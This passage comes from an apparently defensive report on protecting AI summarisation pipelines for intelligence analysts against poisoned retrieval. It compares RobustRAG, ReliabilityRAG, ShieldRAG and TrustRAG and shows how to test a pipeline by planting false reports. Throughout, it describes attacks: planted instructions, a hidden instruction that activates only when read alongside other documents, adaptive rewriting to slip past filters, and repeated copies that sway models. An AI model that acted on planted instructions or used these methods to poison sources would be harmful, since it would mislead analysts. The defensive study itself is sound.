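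Shen and colleagues compared this with RobustRAG's keyword method, using GPT-4o-mini and ten documents. They replaced either the top or the bottom document with a planted instruction.

| Method | News: no attack | News: top planted | News: bottom planted | Biographies: no attack | Biographies: top planted | Biographies: bottom planted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 77 | 49 | 64 | 81 | 66 | 10 |
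| RobustRAG | 71 | 68 | 70 | 61 | 60 | 61 |
| ReliabilityRAG | 76 | 70 | 76 | 80 | 78 | 79 |

ReliabilityRAG lowered clean accuracy by only about one point on each task. It did much better than RobustRAG on biographies because the summariser could read whole documents instead of a list of keywords. With Mistral 7B, the typical time per question rose from 0.17 to 0.61 seconds, and the separate readings took up most of that time.

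Checking every possible set becomes too slow beyond about 20 documents. For 50 documents, the program draws 20 random pairs, favouring higher-ranked documents, and treats each pair as one point in the graph. This version depends heavily on the ranking. With Mistral 7B, a planted document ended up in the final selection for 61% of questions when it was at the top of the list, compared with 1% when it was at the bottom.

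Shen and colleagues trust search rank because, they argue, search companies have spent more than two decades making it hard to push a bad page to the top. Xiang and colleagues leave rank out because attackers can manipulate it. For intelligence work, Xiang's position looks safer. Few pages will cover what happened at one port last week, so a planted article that matches the wording of the analyst's question could easily rank first. A team could instead order the documents by its own ratings of the sources, and ReliabilityRAG would work the same way.

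ReliabilityRAG's guarantee is also less firm than that of a simple vote, because it assumes that the adversary controls at most a fifth of the documents and that the contradiction checker rarely makes mistakes. With 20 documents, four of them planted, the proof holds only if the checker finds false contradictions in at most about 3% of the pairs of honest documents. The checker was right about 91% of the time on a standard test and 70% on a deliberately difficult one. Those tests use other kinds of sentences, but a team can't assume that its own checker meets the condition.

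In simulations with a less accurate checker, planted documents rarely entered the chosen set until they made up more than about three of 10 documents, or seven of 20. But the simulations treated the checker's mistakes as independent, whereas a carefully worded false article could fool the checker in every comparison with an honest one.

A hidden instruction in a document could also stay inactive when the model reads that document alone, then take effect when the summariser reads it with others. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that their proof doesn't cover this. RobustRAG avoids the problem when it has the model read each passage separately.

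### Summaries longer than one answer

Most of these tests use questions with one short answer, but an analyst usually wants several paragraphs on where the battery is, when it arrived, how many launchers it has and how good the evidence is.

Reading reports separately loses the connections between them. Suppose the satellite image showed no launchers at the port on Monday and the correspondent saw some on Wednesday. Someone who reads both reports can conclude that the battery arrived in between, but a program that reads them separately gets one "no" and one "yes" and records a contradiction. Xiang and colleagues suggest splitting such questions into simpler ones, like whether there were launchers on Monday and whether there were any on Wednesday, which works if somebody already knows which dates matter.

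A long summary also contains many claims, and each needs its own vote. If only the correspondent counted the launchers, his figure has one vote, so a single altered report could overturn it, even if many reports support the claim that a battery is present. Most of the useful detail in a summary will have similarly little support. When RobustRAG wrote biographies with the keyword method, it kept only phrases that appeared in at least four out of ten answers. At the port, that rule would remove the launcher count, the official's denial and the satellite image, the last two of which have only two reports between them.

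ReliabilityRAG keeps more detail, but its checker was trained on pairs of sentences and may be less reliable at comparing long reports that each make a dozen claims. The biography tests are only weak evidence on this point, since the planted texts were fairly short and a language model did the grading.

The most serious problem for intelligence work is that voting guards against a single false source by ignoring the minority, so it also ignores a lone correct report. If every report of a battery came from a deception and only the satellite image was right, a vote would discard the image. ReliabilityRAG would remove the image before it reached the summariser, as would a contradiction filter. Grouping by root doesn't fix this in the port case, where the majority is still three to two.

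Xiang and colleagues set aside cases where poisoned passages outnumber clean ones, arguing that even people couldn't answer correctly from the passages alone. But an analyst also knows that satellites are harder to corrupt than informants, and she can ask for another image.

So the pipeline should keep the reports on the losing side and show them to the analyst. Shen and colleagues propose that future versions detect several large, internally consistent sets of sources and summarise each one. For the port, the result might read, "Three original sources report a battery. Two, including a satellite image, contradict them." Ordinary software should add the tally, because a summariser might leave it out. A lone planted report no longer decides the answer, but it stays visible and takes up some of the analyst's time.

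### Searching again for each answer

Some newer methods look for more evidence before choosing between answers. Wei, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *ShieldRAG*, describe one that works in several steps:

1. The program retrieves five documents and removes those that share unusually few or unusually many words with the question.
2. The model draws a candidate answer from each remaining document.
3. For each candidate, the model writes a new search query, and the program retrieves up to five more documents. It excludes the documents that produced the candidates.
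4. The model discards unsupported or conflicting claims from the new documents and separately writes down what it already knows about the question.
5. The model writes the final answer from the new evidence and its own knowledge.

In the port case, one search would look for evidence that the battery is at the port and another for evidence that it isn't. The candidate answers don't go into the final step, which makes it harder for a planted answer to pass directly into the output.

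Wei and colleagues planted up to five documents per question, mixing three kinds of attack. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B on Natural Questions. "False" means the model gave the attacker's answer.

| Method | Correct, none planted | Correct, one planted | False, one planted | Correct, five planted | False, five planted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 79% | 61% | 22% | 30% | 64% |
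| RobustRAG | 56% | 50% | 15% | 29% | 58% |
| TrustRAG | 76% | 78% | 3% | 68% | 13% |
| ShieldRAG | 87% | 84% | 3% | 77% | 5% |

RobustRAG was bound to do badly with five planted documents, because its guarantee holds only if most of the retrieved documents are clean, and the planted ones can fill most of the five retrieval places. ShieldRAG did best, but it has no formal guarantee and took almost five times as long as the ordinary pipeline.

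The second search draws on the same collection as the first, so it can return more planted documents. With five planted documents per question, it did so for 58% of the questions, compared with 96% without the rule against reusing documents. The final answer was still the attacker's in only 5% of cases, so something other than clean evidence was protecting it.

As with TrustRAG, much of that protection probably came from the model's memory. Without any documents, the same model answered 81% of these questions correctly, compared with 77% for ShieldRAG under the heaviest attack. On the other two sets of questions, the model scored 56% and 82% without documents, and ShieldRAG scored 57% and 80% under attack. So when the collection was badly poisoned, ShieldRAG did about as well as the model did without documents. Wei and colleagues did not separately test questions about events too recent for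 the model to know.

Five planted documents per question is also far fewer than something like the Pravda network publishes. With only five, the first search may retrieve several and leave few for the second to find. In the port case, the first search might return five of the six website articles. The second would exclude those five, find the sixth and count it as new evidence, because ShieldRAG excludes documents rather than roots. Excluding everything that shares a root with the first results would be better, but it would still miss copies that nobody had recognised.

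An adversary can also adapt to the method. On a harder set of questions, Wei and colleagues let an attacker who knew the word-overlap limits rewrite the planted documents up to ten times per question. The share of false answers rose from 20% to 27%. They did not test an attacker who plants separate documents for the second round of searches. This might take little effort on a narrow topic, because a search for the false answer would find the planted pages and a search for the true one might find nothing.

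Checking a different kind of source, such as a new satellite image, is therefore more useful than searching the same websites again.

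## What a summariser does with source warnings

A pipeline can rate every source correctly, group every report by its original source and still produce a misleading summary. The language model that writes the summary may ignore the ratings. It may also use them but leave them out of the text, so the analyst can't tell a strong claim from a weak one.

### Which sources models favour

In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) tested how 13 open models, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, choose between sources that disagree. They gave each model two small tables about an invented person, building or company. The tables differed in one detail, such as a date of birth, and the model had to pick one version. They first showed the tables without sources, then attributed them to invented sources and measured how much the probability of each answer changed.

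All 13 models favoured a table with a source over one without. Overall, they ranked government agencies first, then newspapers, then private individuals and social media accounts. They also favoured newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers, although an adversary can buy followers.

This order may suit many subjects, but it's a poor fit for the port. The government source there is the port official, who may have orders to deny that the battery arrived. The partner's informant is a private individual, a type of source the models rank near the bottom, but the analyst gives him more weight than any other source that reports a battery. So the service has to supply its own ratings.

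Asking a model which sources are credible does not reliably show which ones it favours. When Schuster and colleagues asked models which of two sources was more credible, the answers contradicted the models' earlier choices in 38 of 195 comparisons.

### Repetition can outweigh the source

The researchers then set social media accounts against a government agency and repeated the social media version in different ways.

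| How the social media version appeared | Average change in preference | Source the models favoured |
|---|---|---|
| Two copies, from two accounts | 33.9 points | Social media |
| Two copies, from the same account | 30.0 points | Social media |
| One copy, naming two accounts | 6.2 points | Government |

Two copies from one account had almost as much effect as two copies from different accounts. One copy that named both accounts had little effect. The models were therefore responding mainly to the repeated text, not to the number of sources. In the port case, the pipeline should show the summariser the anonymous post once, with a note that six websites repeat it.

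An instruction to assess the credibility of the sources and ignore simple repetition helped, but in most cases it didn't restore the original order. Fine-tuning worked better. The team trained a copy of Gemma 3 (4 billion parameters) to give the same answers when a table appeared twice as the original model gave when it appeared once. Together with a prompt about credibility, this cut the effect of repetition by up to 79.2%, from 45.9 points to 9.6, in tests that set a government source against repeated text with no source. The model kept 72.5% of its original preference for the government source.

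The team trained the model on newspapers and private individuals and tested it on other types of source, so it had learned something fairly general. But they fine-tuned only one small model, tested it on exact copies and never asked it for a summary. As Schuster and colleagues acknowledge, removing the duplicates beforehand would also have worked in such a simple setting. A service that already groups reports by root gets much of the same benefit without retraining each new model.

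### Recognising the better source without using it

Zhang, Jiang and Lu invented 500 scenarios with conflicting reports for *What Counts as Evidence?* (2026), such as reports that disagree about which cabinet holds a binder. In one test, one source had been right in seven of eight earlier cases and its rival in four of eight. The researchers asked 13 models which source had the better record and, in a separate request, which answer the evidence supported. They then swapped only the two track records and measured how much the models' choices changed.

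If a model always chose the source with the better record, the swap would move its choices by 100 points. That would be sensible, because a source that is right half the time on a two-answer question provides no information. A second test compared reports based on separate observations with reports based on the same one. The table shows results for six of the models on the 300 most tightly controlled scenarios.

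| Model | Identified the better record | Moved by swapping track records | Moved by separate observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100.0 points | 0.7 points |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100% | 88.3 | 26.9 |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73.0 | 18.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33.0 | 55.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6.3 | 70.2 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0.0 | 0.4 |

All six models almost always identified the better record but differed widely in whether they used it. Qwen3.8-27B identified it 99.5% of the time, yet swapping the records had no effect on its choices.

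GPT-6 Sol sometimes takes shared origins into account, despite its 0.7 result. In a simpler test, two speakers either relayed the same observation or each had their own, and this difference moved GPT-6 Sol's choices by 42.3 points and GPT-5.4's by 75.0. The response depends on how the evidence is arranged, so one number isn't enough to describe how a model treats shared origins.

Always trusting the source with the better track record is also risky, as Garbo's case showed. The service can allow for this by including the probability of capture when it weights its sources, but a model given only a list of past successes can't make that adjustment.

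### Changing the model can undo a safeguard

Suppose a team puts each source's track record in the prompt, tests the pipeline with GPT-6 Sol, and finds that the records strongly affect the answers. If the team then switches to GPT-5.4 and that model behaves as it did in the experiment, the track records will have very little effect, even though the prompt and reports are the same. Switching from GPT-5.4 to GPT-6 Sol could weaken a safeguard that relies on notes about shared roots.

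The team would get no error message, and an ordinary accuracy test would probably not reveal the problem. Both models identified the better record every time and answered every question correctly when a trusted record settled it. They differed only when the evidence conflicted, which is when an analyst most needs the ratings. A supplier could cause the same problem by updating a model that the team never chose to change.

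### Writing down how to weigh the evidence

Zhang and colleagues tried to make three Qwen models use the information they already had by restating the facts about the sources just before the final question, either in prose or as a structured list called a ledger. In the last version, they followed the ledger with a general rule. The model was told to consider each source's record, the quality and independence of the evidence and the time of the events. It was also told not to count repeated reports of the same evidence as corroboration or base its answer on the order of the text.

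The table shows how far swapping the track records moved each model's choices, in points.

| Prompt | Qwen3.5-9B | Qwen3.5-27B | Qwen3.6-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.4 | 1.0 | 4.6 |
| Facts restated in prose | 0.2 | 25.6 | 13.6 |
| Same facts in a ledger | 0.2 | 25.2 | 17.8 |
| Ledger and weighting rule | 0.6 | 64.4 | 65.0 |

The rule added 39.2 and 47.2 points in the two larger models and almost nothing in the smallest. But it did raise the effect of independent observations in the smallest model from 36.2 to 58.2 points.

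Putting the facts in a ledger instead of prose made little difference to how the models used track records, but it raised the larger models' response to independent observations by about 10 points. Restating the facts in either form also made the larger models much less sensitive to the order of the reports. In Qwen3.5-27B, the effect of order fell from 41.8 points to 6.6 with prose, but in the smallest model it rose from 16.7 to 26.4.

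A written rule is easy to add, so a team should probably include one. Even with the rule, swapping the records left the larger models' choices unchanged in at least a third of the scenarios, so a team shouldn't rely on the rule alone to apply a rating.

### Lost hedges and attributions

Even a model that weighs the evidence well can express the result too confidently by dropping a *hedge*, a word or phrase that marks uncertainty, such as "may" or "appears to". Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, asked models to rewrite sentences from scientific papers and radiology reports. Another model judged whether the new version was more or less certain than the original. In one case, a radiologist had listed a lung disease as a possible explanation for a finding, and the paraphrase gave it as the explanation.

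Models changed the level of certainty in up to 75% of cases when they rewrote scientific findings as news. Most models raised it 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it. Larger models had the problem too. Claude Opus 4.7 changed the certainty in 56% of rewrites and GPT-5.4 in 46%, though GPT-5.4 more often lowered it than raised it.

The errors can build up as text passes through several steps. A foreign newspaper report could easily go through translation, a partner's summary and two more summaries before an analyst reads it. When Claude Haiku 4.5 paraphrased radiology sentences, 20% expressed more certainty than the originals after one round, and 40% did after five. But for the scientific sentences, most of the change came in the first round.

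The models did better on whole documents, which are closer to an analyst's work. They changed the certainty of 15–25% of the claims from scientific abstracts and 2–5% of the sentences from radiology reports. Belem and colleagues treat these figures as initial evidence because they haven't fully checked that method against human judgements. People also disagreed a good deal about which of two sentences sounded more certain. Telling the models to preserve meaning and certainty and add nothing unsupported made increases and decreases in certainty about equally common, but around 40% of the sentences still changed in certainty.

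Summarisers may also drop some kinds of hedge more than others. *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (2026), a study of Japanese videos, found that summarising mainly removed conversational hedges, while formal ones became relatively more prominent. If this holds for intelligence reports, an informant's "I think I saw launchers" is more likely to lose its hedge than a satellite company's "possible launchers". The pipeline could record each source's stated certainty in a separate field before any model rewrites the report.

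Summarisers can also drop attributions. Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Not Wrong, But Untrue*, gave ChatGPT, Gemini and NotebookLM up to 300 documents about attempts to ban TikTok in the United States and asked questions a reporter might ask. Of the 40 answers, 12 contained at least one unsupported statement. Typically, the tools added their own interpretation or presented someone's opinion as fact, such as a senator's view of TikTok's dangers. Few of the unsupported statements involved invented names or numbers.

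NotebookLM, which attaches citations to its answers, made such errors in 13% of its answers, compared with 40% for each of the other two tools. These rates are rough because Hagar and colleagues had one person mark all the answers, and the tools date from mid-2025. But this type of error is serious in intelligence work. If a summary changes "the partner's informant reports a battery" to "there is a battery", the analyst can no longer ask how far to trust the informant.

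### Keeping disagreement in the summary

A summary can also hide disagreements between sources. Guan (2026), in *Attributable by Construction*, tested systems on 245 news stories whose sources contradicted each other. A language model that summarised the articles with citations gave both sides of only 18% of the conflicts. It typically reported a single figure as if the sources agreed.

ConflictScore, which Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026) developed, measures how often this happens. A language model splits a summary into single claims and compares each claim with each source document. It labels the document as supporting the claim, contradicting it or irrelevant. A claim is in conflict if at least one document supports it and at least one contradicts it. Two scores follow:

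- The count score is the share of the summary's claims that are in conflict.
- The ratio score is the number of contradicting documents divided by the number that either support or contradict the claim, averaged over all claims.

A lower score is better on both measures. In the port case, eight reports support the claim "a battery is at the port" and two contradict it, so the claim is in conflict, with a ratio of 2/10, or 0.2. If the pipeline counts roots instead, the ratio is 2/5, or 0.4. The copied post therefore makes an overconfident claim score better, so a team should run the calculation on roots.

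Now suppose the summary contains the sentence "some sources report a battery and others contradict them". A document counts as supporting a claim if it supports any part of it, so all ten reports count as supporting this sentence, and its ratio is zero. The method therefore gives a summary a better score for acknowledging the disagreement.

On 2,293 test cases, the method was 93% accurate at detecting whether documents conflicted. Liu and colleagues then had three models write short reports on 100 contested subjects. About half of the claims were in conflict, and instructions to be balanced barely helped. For GPT-5.4-mini, the share of claims in conflict fell from 51.3% to 50.4% with a brief instruction and to 50.2% with detailed rules. For Qwen3-32B, the detailed rules raised it from 53.9% to 55.8%.

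The scoring may be part of the problem. If the first step splits "A reports a battery, but B denies it" into two claims, each may count as taking a side. A team that trained its summariser to get a low score could therefore discourage the clear attribution that analysts need.

Giving the model a list of the conflicts and having it answer again is more promising. When four models did this on a multiple-choice test built around common misconceptions, their accuracy rose by 1.0 to 4.1 points, more than with a general instruction to consider the evidence. In one failure, a model had correctly answered that chewing gum is legal in Singapore, but changed its answer because more documents contradicted it than supported it. ConflictScore treats all documents as equally reliable, so an adversary could make a true claim look contested by planting one denial.

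### Summaries that come back as sources

A finished summary often goes into the same store as the reports. When another analyst asks about the port a week later, the search may return that summary along with the original reports, and the summariser may treat it as one more source.

The five roots in the port case give a 27% chance of a battery. Suppose the pipeline gives the stored summary a likelihood ratio of 4, the same as the partner's human source, because the summary is a finished product from a trusted service and mostly describes reports of a battery. The estimate rises to 60%. If the pipeline also counts the second summary as a new source, the estimate rises to 86%, although nobody has observed anything new. The same can happen between two services that exchange summaries.

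Rewriting a text hides its connection to its source. *RAG Collapse* (2026) describes a simulation in which researchers remove the citations from a model's answers, turn the answers into online articles and add them to the material the model reads. A later program would have trouble tracing such an article to its source, because the article has neither the citations nor the original wording.

Liu (2026), in *When Generated Information Returns*, measured what happens to false claims in a similar loop. Four models wrote news articles over five rounds from a mixture of false and accurate accounts. In one version, the material included the previous round's articles, and in the other, outside accounts replaced them. By the last round, reusing the articles had made new ones 7.3 percentage points more likely to contain the complete false claim, whether or not they rejected it, but 8.3 points less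 likely to endorse it.

An article that attributes a false claim to someone and leaves the matter open still gives the next writer every detail of the claim. The rewriting experiments suggest that the cautious wording may then disappear, though the effect varied between facts and models, and the material contained three false accounts for every accurate one. When Liu removed the false details from the recirculated articles, the errors hardly decreased, because outside accounts kept supplying false details. Cleaning up old summaries is therefore unlikely to help much while the original false reports remain in the store.

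*From Agent Traces to Trust* recommends recording each stored item's origin, later changes and period of validity. Software can easily lose such records. *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (2026) describes a program that merged stored notes and rebuilt their labels from a fixed list of fields. It dropped everything not on the list, including the number of notes behind each conclusion. An early version of the count also included a note twice if the language model listed it twice. The developers now test that merging preserves this information.

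The pipeline should also keep the original reports unchanged. *EdgeMem* (2026), which traces 27 failures in systems that store model-written notes, concludes that later steps can rarely recover what a model leaves out of a note. The pipeline can keep the originals and read them only when needed. The system in *From Lossy to Verified* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) searches summaries first and opens the original records only when the summaries aren't enough. It was right 85.1% of the time, compared with 87.3% when it always read the originals, and it processed 54% less text.

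For intelligence work, a stored summary is best used as an index to help the pipeline find the original reports. Software can give the summary a likelihood ratio of 1 so that it never changes the estimate.

### Four ways to pass on the ratings

A team can put the ratings in the prompt, apply them before the model writes anything, give the model a table of claims, or require a citation for each claim.

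**Putting ratings in the prompt** is the easiest option, and AuthRank passes its scores to the model this way. The analyst can't tell how much the ratings affected the summary, and they may have much less effect on a new model.

With **weighting before generation**, the model only writes up a view that has already been calculated. *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* (Aghaebe, Apekey and colleagues, 2026) tested this on film reviews. A model extracted each critic's opinion of aspects such as the plot and the acting. Ordinary software then calculated the overall view that disagreed least with the critics as a group, and a language model wrote it up. Another model graded how well each summary showed disagreement, on a scale from 1 to 10. Scores for five models ranged from 1.2 to 6.7 when the models combined the reviews themselves, and from 5.1 to 6.8 when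 software combined them first.

Weighting in advance therefore made the choice of model matter less, but it lowered GPT-5's score from 6.7 to 5.1. The test also used film reviews, which have no correct answer, and it included no adversary. Six fake critics would shift the calculated view just as six copied articles shift a vote, so grouping by root still has to come before weighting. Even choosing the main points before writing seems to help. *Principled Content Selection to Generate Diverse and Personalized Multi-Document Summaries* (2025) reports that this covered more of the source documents than simply asking for a summary.

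**A table of claims** keeps more of the detail. In Guan's system, a model lists the claims in each document and copies the words that support each one. Ordinary software searches the document for those words and drops any claim whose quotation it can't find. The system then groups claims with the same meaning and links those that contradict each other. The model writes the summary from this table and must end every sentence with the labels of the claims it used. Software deletes any sentence without a valid label.

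This system gave both sides of 61% of the conflicts in the news stories, compared with 18% for the ordinary model and 22% for a system that selected source passages before writing. It attributed each side to the right source 73% of the time. People needed 9 seconds to check a claim, compared with 31 seconds when the citation pointed to a whole document. The system cost about eight times as much to run, which seems acceptable for a summary that someone will check carefully.

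The labels guarantee only that each sentence leads to a real passage. The model can still misread the passage, fill in the wrong date or place, or group claims that differ slightly. Guan's system also groups claims by meaning, not by root, and treats a claim as more important if more documents contain it, so without changes it would favour the copied post. An intelligence service would need to add a column for the root and count roots instead of documents.

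**Citations for each claim** let the analyst check the text, but they don't affect how the model weighs the evidence. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) covers 14 models that wrote research reports. For 12 of them, more than 94% of the links worked, but the share of claims that the cited pages supported ranged from 24% to 77%. *Where did you get that?* (2025), a study of citations for analysts, asks reviewers to mark whether a cited sentence supports the summary, doesn't support it or is unclear, and whether it refutes any part of the summary. A reviewer can mark "support" when the source backs only part of a sentence, so short sentences with one claim each are easier to check.

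| Design | Who applies the weights | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings in the prompt | The language model | The effect varies between models |
| Weighting before generation | Ordinary software | The result can hide the reasons behind it |
| Table of claims | Software or the model | Higher cost, and errors in extraction and grouping |
| Citations for each claim | Nobody | A real citation may not support the claim, or may support a planted one |

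These designs work well together. Software can calculate the estimate and fill in the table, the model can turn the table into prose, and the analyst can use the citations to check the result. The prompt should still contain the weighting rule, because the model determines what the prose emphasises.

### Two summaries of the port

For the port case, the summariser could receive this table instead of ten separate reports:

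| Root | What it reports | Reports | Likelihood ratio | Caveat to keep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1, anonymous post | Battery | 6 websites | 1.5 | Nobody knows who wrote it |
| R2, newspaper correspondent | Battery | 1 | 3 | May share an origin with R3 |
| R3, partner's informant | Battery | 1 | 4 | May not have seen the launchers himself |
| R4, port official | No battery | 1 | 1/1.5 | May have orders to deny it |
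| R5, satellite image | No launchers visible | 1 | 1/8 | May predate the battery's arrival |

Software would supply the 27% estimate and the count of three roots against two, and the model would have to copy both unchanged.

A summariser that received only the ten reports might write:

> An air-defence battery has arrived at the port, according to multiple local media outlets and intelligence sources. A port official has denied the reports.

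The summary is fluent, and a careless reader could find a citation for nearly every phrase, but it presents a claim with a 27% chance of being true as a fact. "Multiple local media outlets" refers to one correspondent and six copies of an anonymous post, and "intelligence sources" refers to a single informant. The summary omits the satellite image, the strongest single piece of evidence. The only remaining source that disputes the claim is an official whom many readers would expect to deny it anyway.

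With the table, the summary could read:

> The battery is unlikely to be at the port (27%, up from 20% before these reports). Confidence in this estimate is low because it depends heavily on one satellite image and on two sources that may not be independent. Three original sources report a battery: a partner service's informant (R3), a newspaper correspondent (R2) and an anonymous post that six websites repeat (R1). Two contradict them: a satellite image that shows no launchers (R5) and a port official (R4). The image may predate the battery's arrival, and the official may have orders to deny that the battery is there. The estimate falls to 11% if the correspondent and the informant share an origin, and rises to 75% if the satellite image is excluded. The partner should be able to say how its informant learned of the battery. A new satellite image would also help.

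The first sentence contains the claim and its probability, so someone who copies only that sentence keeps the uncertainty. The confidence level has its own sentence, as ICD 203 requires. The six websites appear once, as copies of one post. Each source has a label that leads to the original report, and each caveat is next to the evidence it concerns. The analyst can see which two facts would change the answer most, and ask for them.

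The second summary is much longer, and an analyst who has to cover a dozen ports may read only its first line. The pipeline should therefore store the whole summary with a list of the roots behind it, R1 to R5, so that next week's search doesn't return it as a new root, R6.

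## Testing the pipeline and working while poisoning is suspected

A team that has rated its sources, grouped their reports and put both into a table of claims still doesn't know how well the whole pipeline works, because the published tests used other models, other documents and mostly short questions. The team can learn more by planting its own false reports and checking the resulting summaries.

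### Planting known false reports

The test needs a closed copy of the pipeline, with the same models and instructions, a frozen copy of the store, and no connection to working analysts or partner services. Without this separation, the team could poison its own archive. ODNI's *ICD 505 Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the directive on AI for US intelligence agencies, allows staff to use malicious techniques against an agency's AI only if the agency's chief AI officer approves in advance.

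The team then picks questions whose answers it knows. The questions should concern events after the models' training ended, because a model that remembers the answer will seem to resist the planted reports. The team can use recently settled cases or invented ones like the port. For each question, someone writes false reports and lists them in a file that the pipeline can't read. If the pipeline searches the live web, software can insert the false text into the results as they come back, as Zhang and colleagues did with their web research agents.

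To learn which safeguard failed, the team varies the number of reports, the number of roots they appear to have, and the rating of the source. Four versions of a false claim about the battery might be:

| Planted reports | Apparent roots | Source rating | What should happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Low | The estimate rises slightly |
| 6 | 1 | Low | The estimate rises no further than with one report |
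| 6 | 6 | Low | The estimate rises further, and the summary mentions possible common control |
| 1 | 1 | High | The estimate rises, and the summary shows how much depends on this source |

If six copies of a report move the estimate further than a single copy, the grouping has failed. If a low-rated source moves the estimate as far as a high-rated one, the summariser is probably not using the ratings.

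The team should also plant false denials, because an adversary may want to hide a battery. It should add true reports from new sources as well, to see whether the pipeline suppresses them. The team should run each version several times, because a model can write different summaries of the same reports.

A small test can't show that failures are rare. If the pipeline makes no mistakes in 100 independent trials, its true error rate could still be as high as 3%. Trials that reuse the same planted reports aren't independent, so the uncertainty is larger.

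### What to measure

The most obvious measure is the share of summaries that reach a wrong conclusion. The scorer should separate summaries that assert the planted claim from those that mention and reject it.

A second measure is how many genuine reports the pipeline suppresses. For each question, the team lists the genuine reports a good summary would need and counts those missing.

The team also needs to check stated confidence against accuracy. Of the claims that the summaries rate about 70% likely, roughly 70% should be true. The *Brier score* measures this by squaring the gap between each stated probability and the outcome (1 for true, 0 for false) and averaging the results, so lower is better. If there is no battery at the port, an estimate of 74% from counting all ten reports separately scores 0.55, while the 27% from counting roots scores 0.07. If there is a battery, the scores are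 0.07 and 0.53. The better method can score worse on a single case, so the team needs many cases to compare the two.

Time to discovery runs from when a planted report enters the store until someone marks it as suspect. The team should also count the planted reports that nobody finds. If analysts find five of ten within two days and miss the rest, an average based only on the five they found would make the pipeline look much safer than it is. The number of summaries that used each report before its discovery also matters, because someone would have to correct them all.

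### What an average success rate hides

Researchers usually judge a defence by how often attacks still succeed or how many it prevents. Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, found that these averages can hide errors the defence itself causes. They ran each question under four conditions, with and without planted passages and with and without the defence, and kept everything else the same.

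One test ran Llama 3 8B with PoisonedRAG's planted passages on 100 questions from Natural Questions and 100 from HotpotQA, a set of questions that need facts from more than one document. On HotpotQA, with one planted passage per question and no defence, 60 responses contained the attacker's answer. Adding a version of TrustRAG removed it from 20 of those but introduced it into 20 others, so the total was still 60. Counting only the prevented attacks would make it look as if TrustRAG had stopped a third of them.

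Some of those 60 answers mentioned the attacker's claim but rejected it. When Dahal and Xiong read the 40 answers that had changed, they confirmed 16 of the 20 improvements but only 6 of the 20 new errors. In the other 14, the model had questioned or rejected the planted evidence. Dahal and Xiong then had a second model judge whether each answer endorsed the false claim. The table gives the number of answers out of 100, with one planted passage per question.

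| Questions | Defence | Contains the attacker's answer | Endorses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | None | 60 | 35 |
| HotpotQA | TrustRAG | 60 | 11 |
| HotpotQA | Instruction to be cautious | 72 | 61 |
| Natural Questions | None | 64 | 42 |
| Natural Questions | RobustRAG keywords | 42 | 20 |
| Natural Questions | TrustRAG | 46 | 7 |
| Natural Questions | Instruction to be cautious | 70 | 55 |

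On Natural Questions, RobustRAG did slightly better than TrustRAG when the researchers checked whether responses contained the attacker's answer, but much worse when they checked whether responses endorsed it. Endorsement is the better measure for an intelligence summary, because a good summary may have to mention a false claim to warn the reader about it.

Telling the model to be cautious about unreliable evidence made it endorse more false claims. Zhang, Jiang and Lu's weighting rule helped larger models in a different test, but the prompt in that test also gave them facts about each source. A team should test even instructions that look harmless.

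Dahal and Xiong could not establish whether TrustRAG kept its answers useful. On questions without planted passages, the judging model gave an uncertain verdict on whether TrustRAG's answer was correct for 147 of 200 from HotpotQA and 139 of 200 from Natural Questions. A defence can look safe because it makes a model's answers vague. People agreed with 64 of the judge's 69 clear yes-or-no verdicts on endorsement, but another 26 verdicts were uncertain. A team using a model as judge therefore still needs people to check a sample.

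An average over different numbers of planted passages can also mislead. On HotpotQA, two detectors that looked for unusual patterns in the search scores caught 59 of 60 false answers when one passage was planted, but none of 96 when five were. The search returned only five passages, so the planted ones could fill every place and leave no genuine passages to compare them with. Pooling the two tests would give a catch rate of 38%, which is far from the result of either test.

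The defences were adapted from published ones, the models were small, and each group of ten questions shared planted passages, so the exact rates are a poor guide to a modern pipeline. However, the four-condition design is easy to copy and needs only a few extra runs.

### Leaving out one root at a time

Dahal and Xiong also removed planted passages and reran the model to see what its answers depended on. Each HotpotQA question had five planted passages, and in all 96 cases at least one of them was enough by itself to produce the false answer. Removing a single passage may therefore change nothing, because the others still support the same answer. In the port case, deleting one website's article leaves five more, so the team has to remove everything that comes from the same original source.

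Removing each of the five port roots in turn gives:

| Root left out | Chance of a battery | First thing to check |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27% | |
| Satellite image | 75% | When the satellite took it, and what it could see |
| Port official | 36% | Whether he has orders to deny a battery |
| Anonymous post | 20% | Who wrote it |
| Newspaper correspondent | 11% | Whether he exists and visited the quay |
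| Partner's informant | 9% | Whether he saw the launchers himself |

The satellite image is the first thing to verify because it affects the estimate most, and it is the only root whose removal would change the conclusion from "unlikely" to "likely". It is also easy to check, since the company should know when the satellite passed over. The image has the most influence because the analyst considers it the strongest evidence, and the table doesn't suggest that it is false.

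Removing one root at a time misses cases where sources fail together. If one adversary controls both the correspondent and the informant, the analyst should leave out both, which gives 3%. If the official was only repeating what he saw in the satellite image, and the image is out of date, leaving out the official and the image gives 82%. Five roots make ten pairs, so software can test them all.

Sometimes a planted report produces a false answer only when the model combines it with an honest one. Dahal and Xiong tried to build such cases and succeeded in seven of 311 attempts with Llama 3 8B and in none with a larger model. In these cases, removing either report would make the false answer disappear, so a report whose removal changes the answer is not necessarily the planted one.

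The arithmetic in the table takes seconds, but the team should also rerun the whole pipeline without the root, because removing six website articles frees places in the search results that other reports may take.

Leaving out a root treats it as uninformative, which is reasonable when nobody knows whether it is true. But if the team establishes that the adversary planted the anonymous post, the planting is evidence about the battery. Suppose the adversary would plant such a post with probability 0.3 if there were no battery and 0.1 if there were one. The post then has a likelihood ratio of 1/3, and the estimate falls to 8%, compared with 20% if the post is left out. However, an adversary might let a clumsy fake be discovered in order to lower the estimate.

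### Responding to a suspect root

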